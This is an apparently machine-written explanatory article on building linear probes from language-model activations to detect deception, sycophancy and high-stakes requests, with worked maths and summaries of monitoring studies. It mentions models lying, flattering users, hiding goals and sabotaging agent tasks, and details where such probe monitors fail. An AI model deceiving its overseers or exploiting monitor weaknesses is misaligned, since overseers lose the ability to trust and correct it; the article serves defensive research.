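# Linear probes, difference-of-means directions and other feature directions for classifying a language model's behaviour from its activations

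## What does it mean to read a behaviour from a model's activations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it predicts the next word of a text. A fairly simple classifier, called a probe, can often detect aspects of the model's behaviour from these activations, such as whether it is lying, agreeing with a false claim to please the user, or handling a request that could lead to serious harm. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

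One reason to use a probe is that it adds very little computation, because the model already has to compute its activations to answer. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the whole conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes use about a million times less computation than monitors of similar accuracy. Activations can also carry information that is missing from the text. For example, if two models give the same answer word for word, one honestly and one not, nobody could tell them apart from the transcript alone.

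### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions: each head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, gives them weights, and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the current one. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this at token $i$:

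$$m_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_{1,\ell-1},\dots,h_{i,\ell-1})$$

$$h_{i,\ell} = m_{i,\ell} + \mathrm{FeedForward}_\ell(m_{i,\ell})$$

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Usually this vector is the residual stream, $h_{i,\ell}$, though a probe can also read what a single attention head or feed-forward block adds to it. A model with seven or eight billion parameters typically has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B, which many probe experiments use, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector. For a request of 50 tokens, even the smaller model produces about 6.5 million numbers in the residual stream alone, so anyone building a probe has to choose which layers and tokens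 to read.

An activation depends on the earlier text as well as its own token, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, the word "yes" gives a different activation after instructions to be honest than after instructions to deceive. This dependence on context makes it possible to classify behaviour from activations, but it also complicates the task, because the topic, language and tone of the text affect the same few thousand numbers.

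### From an activation to a label

A direction is a vector $w$ with as many entries as the activation $x$. The score of the activation is the dot product of the two:

$$s = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

With three dimensions instead of 4,096, the activation $(2, -1, 3)$ and the direction $(0.5, 1, 1)$ give a score of $1 - 1 + 3 = 3$. The score is how far the activation extends along the direction, multiplied by the direction's length. A threshold turns the score into a label. If the threshold is 2, this activation counts as positive. The activations that score exactly 2 form a plane that divides the space in two, and a linear classifier's boundary is always flat like this. Many probes also add a constant $b$ and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, $\sigma(s+b) = 1/(1+e^{-(s+b)})$, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

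The direction usually comes from logistic regression, which fits weights to separate labelled examples, or from the difference of means, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. A text has many tokens, so a pooling rule such as averaging combines their scores or activations to give one score for the text.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods work only if the behaviour shows up as a direction in the activations. For example, activations from lies must generally be further along some direction $w$ than activations from honest answers. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and experiments can support it or count against it. It has roots in word vectors, where "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman". Even there, how well the pattern held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*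 (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and under 30% in a larger one.

In its strong form, that models represent every feature they use as a direction, the hypothesis is false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. (A straight line can still cut Saturday and Sunday off from the rest of that circle, because they are neighbours. No line in the same plane can cut off Monday, Wednesday and Friday.) The weak form, that some features are directions, is close to irrefutable, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model $M$, layer $l$, feature $f$ and dataset $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$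 keep the average error within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\left(W h_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The choice of $f$ can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In an experiment that the survey discusses, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the board from the activations of a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as "black or white" were right 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified the same pieces as "mine or yours" reached 99%.

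Researchers only partly understand why training produces feature directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified mathematical model to show that next-token prediction and gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions together favour linear representations. But their analysis concerns the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while experiments tend to find the cleanest linear structure in the middle of the network. This mismatch is still an open problem.

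A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model itself may not use it. To test whether it does, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Adding a direction for this purpose is called steering. The word "direction" can also mean two different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a displacement, which leads from one group of activations to another, from a readout, which is a set of weights for scoring activations. If one rewrites all activations in new coordinates, $h' = Ah$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, whereas the weights $w$ have to become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep every score the same. Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, and researchers routinely use one as the other. For example, a difference of means is a displacement that is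 used as a set of weights. There is no general reason to expect the best displacement to also be the best readout.

### From image classes to safety

Linear probes began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers of a trained network, leaving the network itself unchanged. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than an earlier one, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used language models' activations to classify statements as true or false. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences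 on six topics, trained a small neural network rather than a linear classifier on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that single directions separate simple true and false statements well in sufficiently large models. Later work turned to behaviours that matter for safety. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes for deception, and McKenzie and colleagues built probes for high-stakes requests. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy on one model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied probes for sabotage by AI agents that use software tools.

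### What the label describes

These targets differ in kind. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false no matter who writes it or why, so the label "false" describes the text and can be checked against an atlas. Marks and Tegmark deliberately limit themselves to statements like this. If a user asks for a wrong answer about which country Paris is in, and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the reply is false, but the model was only following an instruction.

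McKenzie and colleagues call a situation "high-stakes" when a model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. In one of their training examples, a user asks for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. In a longer conversation, the evidence can be spread over many turns, and either speaker can raise the stakes. No reference work lists which texts are high-stakes, so McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rate each text from 1 to 10. They discarded texts rated between 4 and 7 and checked samples of the labels by hand. A good score on their data therefore means agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear cases.

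A lie is different again, because the label describes a state of the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts a definition in which a liar makes a statement that it knows or believes to be false, and nobody can look up what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained by its developers to claim that the sky is green. The model would produce the same words whether it still believed otherwise and was lying, had come to believe the claim sincerely, or had learned the response as a reflex with no belief behind it.

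Researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the model believes. The MASK procedure asks the model a neutral question three times, adds two questions about related details, and credits the model with a belief only if all the answers are consistent. Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept clear evidence from earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a tool the model has just used, and facts that the model must have learned to do well in training. They call their target a "knowing falsehood", although such a statement can be true if the model is wrong about the facts. A perfect detector of false sentences would therefore disagree with a perfect detector of lies on honest mistakes and on lies that happen to be true. In the purest case that Hollinsworth and colleagues study, two models deny having the same hidden goal but only one of them has it, so a classifier that sees only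 the denials can do no better than chance.

Some published labels do not fit neatly into either category. Bajwa and Poesio count a reply as sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false claim. The label depends on the text and the facts but not on whether the model knew the claim was false, so a model that believed the claim would get the same label as one that was flattering the user.

### How to measure a classifier

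Suppose a probe for high-stakes requests scores ten requests, four high-stakes (the positives) and six ordinary (the negatives). The first row of the table gives its scores on requests of the kind it was trained on, and the second gives its scores on ten texts of a new kind.

| Data | High-stakes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 9, 8, 6, 3 | 7, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 |
| New kind | 13, 12, 10, 7 | 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 |

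AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. The first row has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The requests with scores 9 and 8 each rank above all six ordinary ones, the 6 ranks above five and the 3 ranks above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so it can be used to compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

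Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives that the probe catches when its threshold flags a set share of the negatives. To avoid every false alarm in the first row, the threshold must be above 7, and the probe then catches two of the four positives, a recall of 50%. Allowing false alarms on one in six negatives (a rate of 17%) lowers the threshold to just above 5 and raises recall to 75%. Safety evaluations often set the rate at 1%, where recall can be low even when the AUROC is high. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose for most of their experiments had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

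Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives at one chosen threshold. At a threshold of 4.5, the probe gets three of the four positives right (75%) and four of the six negatives (67%), so its balanced accuracy is 71%. Plain accuracy is almost the same here, at 70%. But a probe that never flagged anything would have a plain accuracy of 60% and a balanced accuracy of only 50%, because six of the ten requests are ordinary and it would get all of those right and every positive wrong.

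An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. In the second row, for example, a probe trained on single requests is tested on long medical dialogues. Every score there is four points higher, which leaves the ranking unchanged and the AUROC at 0.83. But the old threshold of 4.5 now flags all four positives and five of the six negatives, so balanced accuracy drops to 58%. Real changes in the data usually alter the ranking too. The five high-stakes probes of Bajwa and Poesio had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on held-out short synthetic requests like those in their training data. On real multi-turn conversations, the best of the five reached 0.774.

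## How is such a classifier built, step by step?

To build a probe, researchers label a set of texts, run the model on them, store its activations and fit a direction to them using the labels. A short example is instructed pairs, the method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to train deception probes. Bajwa and Poesio rebuilt it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model.

### Writing the texts

The first step is to collect true statements. Bajwa and Poesio take 306 from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Each statement goes into two chats. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the top of a chat) is "You are an honest AI assistant." in one and "You are a deceptive AI assistant." in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant's reply begins with the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers insert these words as if the model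 had written them.

They also cut the last five words of every statement. After "reclassified as", the sentence can still end truthfully or falsely, so the activations may reflect how the model is about to continue. The complete sentence would be true under both prompts, which would make it a poor example of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead feed in the whole statement but ignore the activations at its last five tokens. Cooney and colleagues cut five words and then train on the last five tokens of what remains.

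The label in this recipe is the instruction, and nobody checks whether the model would have lied. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses this kind of label for one dataset. For another, the model writes its own responses without an instruction to deceive, and a second language model sorts them into honest and deceptive ones. These labels describe what the model did, but their accuracy depends on the judging model.

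### Choosing the tokens

The Pluto chat has 56 tokens, and the probe reads only the 7 that belong to the truncated statement. If it also read the system prompt, a direction that only distinguished the word "deceptive" from "honest" would classify every chat correctly, because "deceptive" appears in every positive example and in no negative one. That direction would be useless on a model that lies without being told to.

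The statement's tokens are the same in both chats, so their activations can differ only through what attention brings in from the system prompt. Restricting the probe to these tokens excludes the activations at the word "deceptive" itself, but not the information that attention carries from that word to later tokens. The activations at "Pluto" may represent an intention to mislead, or only the fact that the prompt described a deceptive character.

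The choice of tokens depends on the behaviour. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio read only the assistant's reply, because that is where the model gives in to the user or doesn't. For high-stakes requests, they read all the words of the request, since any of them can be relevant to the stakes. They leave out the formatting markers that the chat template adds around each turn. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the signal.

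### Storing the activations

The model processes each chat once, without generating any text, and the researchers save its activations at the chosen tokens. For 612 chats with about six tokens each, the activations at all 32 layers come to roughly 480 million numbers, or about a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Every later step uses these stored numbers, so the researchers can try another layer or method without running the model again. A pooling rule, such as averaging over the tokens, then combines each chat's activations into one vector.

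Some of the data must be kept out of the fitting. Bajwa and Poesio reserve 20% of the facts for the final test. To choose a layer, they use five-fold cross-validation on the rest. They divide the data into five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. Both chats of a pair always go into the same part. Otherwise the probe would be scored on facts that were in its training data with the opposite label, which would distort the accuracy estimate.

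### Logistic regression

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training activations, with label $y_i = 1$ for a deceptive prompt and $y_i = 0$ for an honest one. Logistic regression usually starts by standardising the inputs. For each coordinate $j$, one subtracts the training mean $m_j$ and divides by the training standard deviation $s_j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - m_j}{s_j}$$

The probability that example $i$ is deceptive is then $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot z_i + b)$, where $w$ is the weight vector, $b$ is a constant called the bias and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise this loss:

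$$L(w,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the correct labels high probabilities. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of $w$. Standardising the coordinates matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. Without standardising, a coordinate with large values could have a big effect on the score through a small weight that adds little to the penalty.

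The penalty is essential with so few examples. About 490 of the 612 chats are left for training, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 490 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe works. Without a penalty, there is also no best $w$, because doubling the length of any $w$ that separates the points perfectly lowers the cross-entropy further.

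No formula gives the minimum, so an algorithm approaches it step by step. Bajwa and Poesio use L-BFGS, a standard algorithm, with at most 1,000 steps. They set $\lambda = 10$, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and leave out the bias. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the penalty and found $\lambda = 1$ best. Software packages weight the two parts of the loss differently, so the same $\lambda$ can give penalties of different strengths. New activations must be standardised with the means and standard deviations from training. Dividing each weight by $s_j$ gives an equivalent direction for raw activations.

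A linear support vector machine replaces the cross-entropy with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* that the two methods gave almost identical directions.

### Difference of means and the Fisher discriminant

The difference of means needs no optimisation. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation under the deceptive prompt and $\mu^-$ the average under the honest one, the direction is

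$$w_{\mathrm{DM}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages. An activation $x$ counts as deceptive if

$$w_{\mathrm{DM}} \cdot x > w_{\mathrm{DM}} \cdot \frac{\mu^+ + \mu^-}{2}$$

This amounts to choosing the class whose average is nearer, which is sensible if the classes are equally common and similarly spread out. The direction is also related to logistic regression. If the classes are the same size and optimisation starts from $w = 0$, the first step points along the difference of means of the standardised activations, and later steps generally turn away from it.

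The Fisher discriminant also takes into account how much the activations vary within each class. The within-class covariance $\Sigma$ is the average, over all training examples, of the products of their deviations from their own class mean $\mu_{y_i}$:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu_{y_i})(x_i - \mu_{y_i})^{\top}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{F}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Among all directions, $w_{\mathrm{F}}$ gives the largest squared gap between the two classes' average scores, relative to the variance of the scores within a class. The threshold can be the same midpoint as before. Marks and Tegmark recommend this correction when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and use the plain difference of means otherwise.

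A two-dimensional example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the honest average is $(0, 0)$ and the deceptive average is $(2, 2)$. Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference of means is $(2, 2)$, with a threshold of 4 at the midpoint $(1, 1)$. The Fisher discriminant is $(2/4,\ 2/1) = (0.5, 2)$, with a threshold of 2.5 at the same midpoint. A new activation $(4, 0)$ scores 8 on the difference of means and is classified as deceptive. It scores 2 on the Fisher discriminant and is classified as honest, because the Fisher discriminant gives less weight to the first coordinate, which varies more within each class.

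With real activations, $\Sigma$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and so about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 490 examples. With so few examples, the estimated $\Sigma$ also has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal or to use the pseudoinverse instead, so in practice the Fisher discriminant also requires choosing a setting.

| | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Fisher discriminant |
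|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Many small steps towards the minimum of a loss | Two averages | Two averages, a covariance matrix and its inverse |
| Settings to choose | Strength of the penalty | None | Usually a constant for the diagonal |
| Refitting at another layer | A new optimisation | Two new averages | A new matrix with millions of entries |

The difference of means can become stable with fairly few examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. He compared directions computed from random subsets of 500 pairs with the direction from all 500. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity to the full direction (1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) was above 0.95 for most datasets. This slightly overstates the stability, because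 the subsets were part of the data they were compared with. A stable direction can also be a poor classifier. For logistic regression, Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts per training set, while Bajwa and Poesio used 1,500 requests per class for their high-stakes probes.

The difference of means takes little compute, so it is useful when searching for a layer. Bajwa and Poesio used it to compare all 32 layers in five-fold cross-validation, which takes 160 fits per behaviour, and then trained every probe at the best layer. They acknowledge that this gives the difference of means a slight advantage over logistic regression, because they chose the layer by how well the difference of means performed there. Cooney and colleagues instead searched over layers, methods and penalties together, separately for each model, on 3,000 validation examples whose questions and system prompts did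 not appear in the test set.

### Setting the threshold and testing

The midpoint is rarely the right threshold for a monitoring system, because it is set without regard to how many false alarms are acceptable. Cooney and colleagues instead set the threshold so that their deception probes flagged 1% of Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The threshold has to be set using the same kind of score it will later be applied to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the token scores over each reply, but their released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

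The threshold should also be set on separate data from the direction, since a probe tends to separate its own training examples better than new ones. When data are scarce, cross-validation avoids the need to set some aside. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, sets its thresholds on "out-of-fold" scores, where each example's score comes from a probe that did not train on it. One of the thresholds is the score that 99% of the error-free examples stay below. The final probe can still train on all the data.

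Raw scores from different methods are not comparable. In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 2 means a probability of 88%. A difference-of-means score doesn't correspond to a probability in this way. It depends on the length of the activation vectors, which varies between layers and models, and it isn't centred on zero. In the two-dimensional example, a score of 3 is below the threshold for one direction and above it for the other. Multiplying a direction and its threshold by ten multiplies every score by ten but changes no decisions. Bajwa and Poesio therefore use AUROC, which needs no threshold, as their main measure.

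On held-out facts, three of the five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000, and the lowest value was 0.948. The probes can therefore distinguish which of the two prompts came before a new fact. The results don't establish how well the probes perform at a 1% false-positive rate, because the test contained only about 60 honest chats, so one false alarm would give a rate of 1.6%.

### What pairing cancels and what it leaves in

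Suppose that the activation for a fact $f$ is the sum of a part that depends on the fact, a part that depends on the prompt, and a remainder that depends on the combination:

$$x_f^{\pm} = c_f + u^{\pm} + e_f^{\pm}$$

Every fact occurs once in each class, so $c_f$ cancels in the difference of means, leaving $u^+ - u^-$ plus the average difference between the remainders. The facts' subject matter, such as planets, whales or grammar, therefore affects the direction only through its interaction with the prompt. As Braun points out, the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two class averages, so pairing the examples differently would give the same direction.

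Pairing reduces the influence of subject matter on the direction, but subject matter still affects the scores. A new text has no paired counterpart, so its score includes $w \cdot c_f$, the part that comes from its subject matter. Two honest texts on different subjects can therefore get quite different scores.

The direction also retains everything else that differs between the prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that the difference would be the model's intention to complete the fact deceptively. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, facts, layer and token. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the choice of facts 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The result shows that the subject of the facts hardly matters,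 but probes that responded to other effects of the prompts, such as playing a role, would give much the same result. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied, and the experiment covered only three layers.

Some errors suggest that such side effects matter. The default prompts in this experiment were "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "a deceptive person". The resulting probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, which the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained with prompts about outright lying classified that answer correctly.

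Bajwa and Poesio call instructed pairs context-defined, because the tokens that the probe reads are identical and only the context differs. One of their test sets, AI Liar, has the same design. In one example, a sales assistant assures a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt is not made of cotton, and the system prompt determines whether this is true. A probe therefore can't detect the lie from the wording of the answer. But the deceptive version of the prompt also promises the assistant a high reward for a sale, so a probe could be responding to the incentive instead.

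In content-defined pairs, the two replies give different answers. In the sycophancy data, for example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or places the city in Kyrgyzstan. A probe could separate such replies by detecting agreement, so 29% of the candid replies agree with a professor who is right. A detector of agreement alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.86 ($0.71 + 0.29/2$). The five probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out examples, so they probably picked up more than agreement. However, every sycophantic reply in these data is false and every candid one is true, so a detector of false statements would get a perfect score without any information about the user's opinion.

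The two texts in a multiple-choice pair differ very little in content. In one of Braun's examples, the question is whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The two texts end in "(A" and "(B", and Braun reads the activation at that letter. Unless the short-sighted answer is A about as often as B, the difference of means will partly reflect the difference between the two letters. High-stakes pairs are even more loosely matched, because they share a general type of situation but not its wording. In one pair, a request for help with designing a park is paired with the request about the failing dam, so vocabulary and tone differ along with the stakes.

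A probe trained on one type of pair may not work on the other. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on context-defined pairs. These probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.992 on AI Liar, but at most 0.706 on Roleplaying, where honest and deceptive answers to the same question differ in wording. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the type of pair may explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate this factor because AI Liar has only 54 examples and the Roleplaying answers are also longer and more varied. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on context-defined pairs, but used the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and their probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. A probe trained on context-defined pairs can therefore still rank content-defined pairs well.

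## Why do the methods find different directions in the same data?

The difference of means depends only on the class averages, while the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression also depend on how activations vary among texts with the same label. As a result, the methods can give very different weights to the same coordinates even when every method separates the classes.

### A two-dimensional example

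Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Deceptive texts average $(1, 0)$ and honest texts average $(-1, 0)$, so the difference of means is $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. This could happen if both coordinates rise with the formality of the text but only the first rises with deception.

The difference of means uses the first coordinate alone. The Fisher discriminant is

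$$w_{\mathrm{F}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix},$$

which ranks texts in the same order as $(1, -0.8)$. The second coordinate is useless on its own, because it has the same distribution in both classes, yet its weight is almost as large as that of the first. It helps because it measures formality, which the classifier can subtract from the first coordinate. Take a text at $(0.5, 1.5)$. Its first coordinate is above the midpoint of 0, so the difference of means classifies it as deceptive. But the second coordinate shows that the text is very formal, and this is enough to explain the first. The score on $(1, -0.8)$ is $0.5 - 1.2 = -0.7$, which means honest. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, the probability that this text is deceptive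 is only 2%.

To get the AUROC, consider the score of a random deceptive text minus the score of a random honest one. With normally distributed activations, this difference has mean $w \cdot \delta$ and variance $2w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average scores of the two classes differ by 2 on both directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.8)$. Scores on the first direction have a within-class variance of 1, which gives $\Phi(1.41) = 0.92$. Scores on the second have a within-class variance of $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, which gives $\Phi(2.36) = 0.99$.

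### The best classifier for Gaussian classes

The Fisher discriminant's advantage in this example follows from a general result. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with different means but the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best possible ranking orders activations by how much more probable they are in one class than in the other. The logarithm of that ratio is

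$$\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu^+)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu^-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^-) = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}.$$

The terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. What remains is the Fisher score plus a constant. No other score, linear or not, can therefore have a higher AUROC on such data, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*

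Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the positive class have the form $w \cdot x + b$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the ratio above plus a constant that depends on how common each class is, so the assumption holds exactly for these Gaussian classes. With enough data and a negligible penalty, the fitted weights converge to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Marks and Tegmark prove the same result by changing coordinates so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix. In those coordinates, the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means coincide.

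If the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms don't cancel and the best boundary is curved. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant then approximate it with different flat boundaries.

### What the penalty does when examples are few

Probe builders rarely have enough data for this convergence, and the direction that logistic regression finds then depends heavily on the penalty. At the minimum of the loss the gradient is zero. For the penalised loss with standardised activations $z_i$, this means

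$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,z_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-p_i)\,z_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=0}p_i\,z_i\right].$$

The logistic regression direction is also a difference between two sums of activations, but with each example weighted by the classifier's error on it.

A very strong penalty forces $w$ close to zero. The classifier then gives every example nearly the same probability, which is ½ if the classes are the same size. All errors have the same magnitude, and

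$$w \approx \frac{n}{4\lambda}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where the means are those of the standardised activations. This is the difference of means. (With classes of unequal size the direction is the same, provided the model has a bias term and the penalty leaves it out.) Standardisation still makes a difference, however. Translated back to raw activations, the weight of coordinate $j$ is its difference of means divided by its variance $s_j^2$. The result is therefore a partial correction for variance, without any correction for correlations between coordinates.

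At the other extreme, if the penalty is tiny and a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, the weight vector $w$ grows very long and the errors shrink exponentially with each example's distance from the boundary. If $w$ has length 10, an example at distance 1 has an error of about $e^{-10}$ and an example at distance 2 about $e^{-20}$, which is 22,000 times smaller. Only the examples nearest the boundary then have much effect on the direction of $w$. As the penalty approaches zero, $w$ approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. A linear support vector machine with no tolerance for errors finds the same direction, which may be why it and logistic regression often give nearly identical probes.

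*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) proves this limit with a bias term included. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that gradient descent with no penalty also converges to it, but extremely slowly, and the direction keeps changing long after the training error has reached zero. In practice, if a probe is trained with a moderate penalty or a limited number of steps, its direction is usually somewhere between the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction.

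The maximum-margin direction depends partly on which examples happened to be in the training set. Lyu and colleagues study two Gaussian classes with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, for which the best direction is the difference between the true means. They simulate 10,000 examples, 15% of them positive, in 4,000 dimensions. A flat boundary separates this training set perfectly, even though it has more examples than dimensions. The scores of the two classes form overlapping normal curves on new examples, but on the training examples the part of each curve that should overlap is missing, and the examples that would have been there sit exactly at the margin. More than half of the positives sit there. As long as the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, the angle between the fitted direction and the best one does not shrink to zero.

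### A second feature that is not orthogonal

Marks and Tegmark use a geometric argument to explain why a good classifier may not point along the feature that it detects. Suppose that a model represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and some unrelated feature along $\theta_f$, and that the two are not at right angles. The statements vary in the second feature independently of whether they are true:

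$$x = \pm\theta_t + a\,\theta_f + \text{noise}$$

The amount $a$ has the same average in both classes, so it cancels in the difference of means, which is exactly $2\theta_t$. But scores along $\theta_t$ also depend on the second feature, because $\theta_t \cdot \theta_f$ isn't zero. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting the direction away from $\theta_f$, which improves classification but makes the direction a worse estimate of the truth direction.

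How far the direction should tilt depends on how much the second feature varies. If $\theta_f$ has length 1, $a$ has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the Fisher discriminant is proportional to

$$\theta_t - \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(\theta_t \cdot \theta_f)\,\theta_f.$$

When $v = 0$, the direction is $\theta_t$. As $v$ grows, the formula removes more of the part of $\theta_t$ that lies along $\theta_f$. The correlation of 0.8 in the two-dimensional example results if a feature with variance 1.6 lies along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, at 45 degrees to $\theta_t = (1, 0)$, with noise of variance 0.2. The formula then gives $(0.56, -0.44)$, which is again proportional to $(1, -0.8)$.

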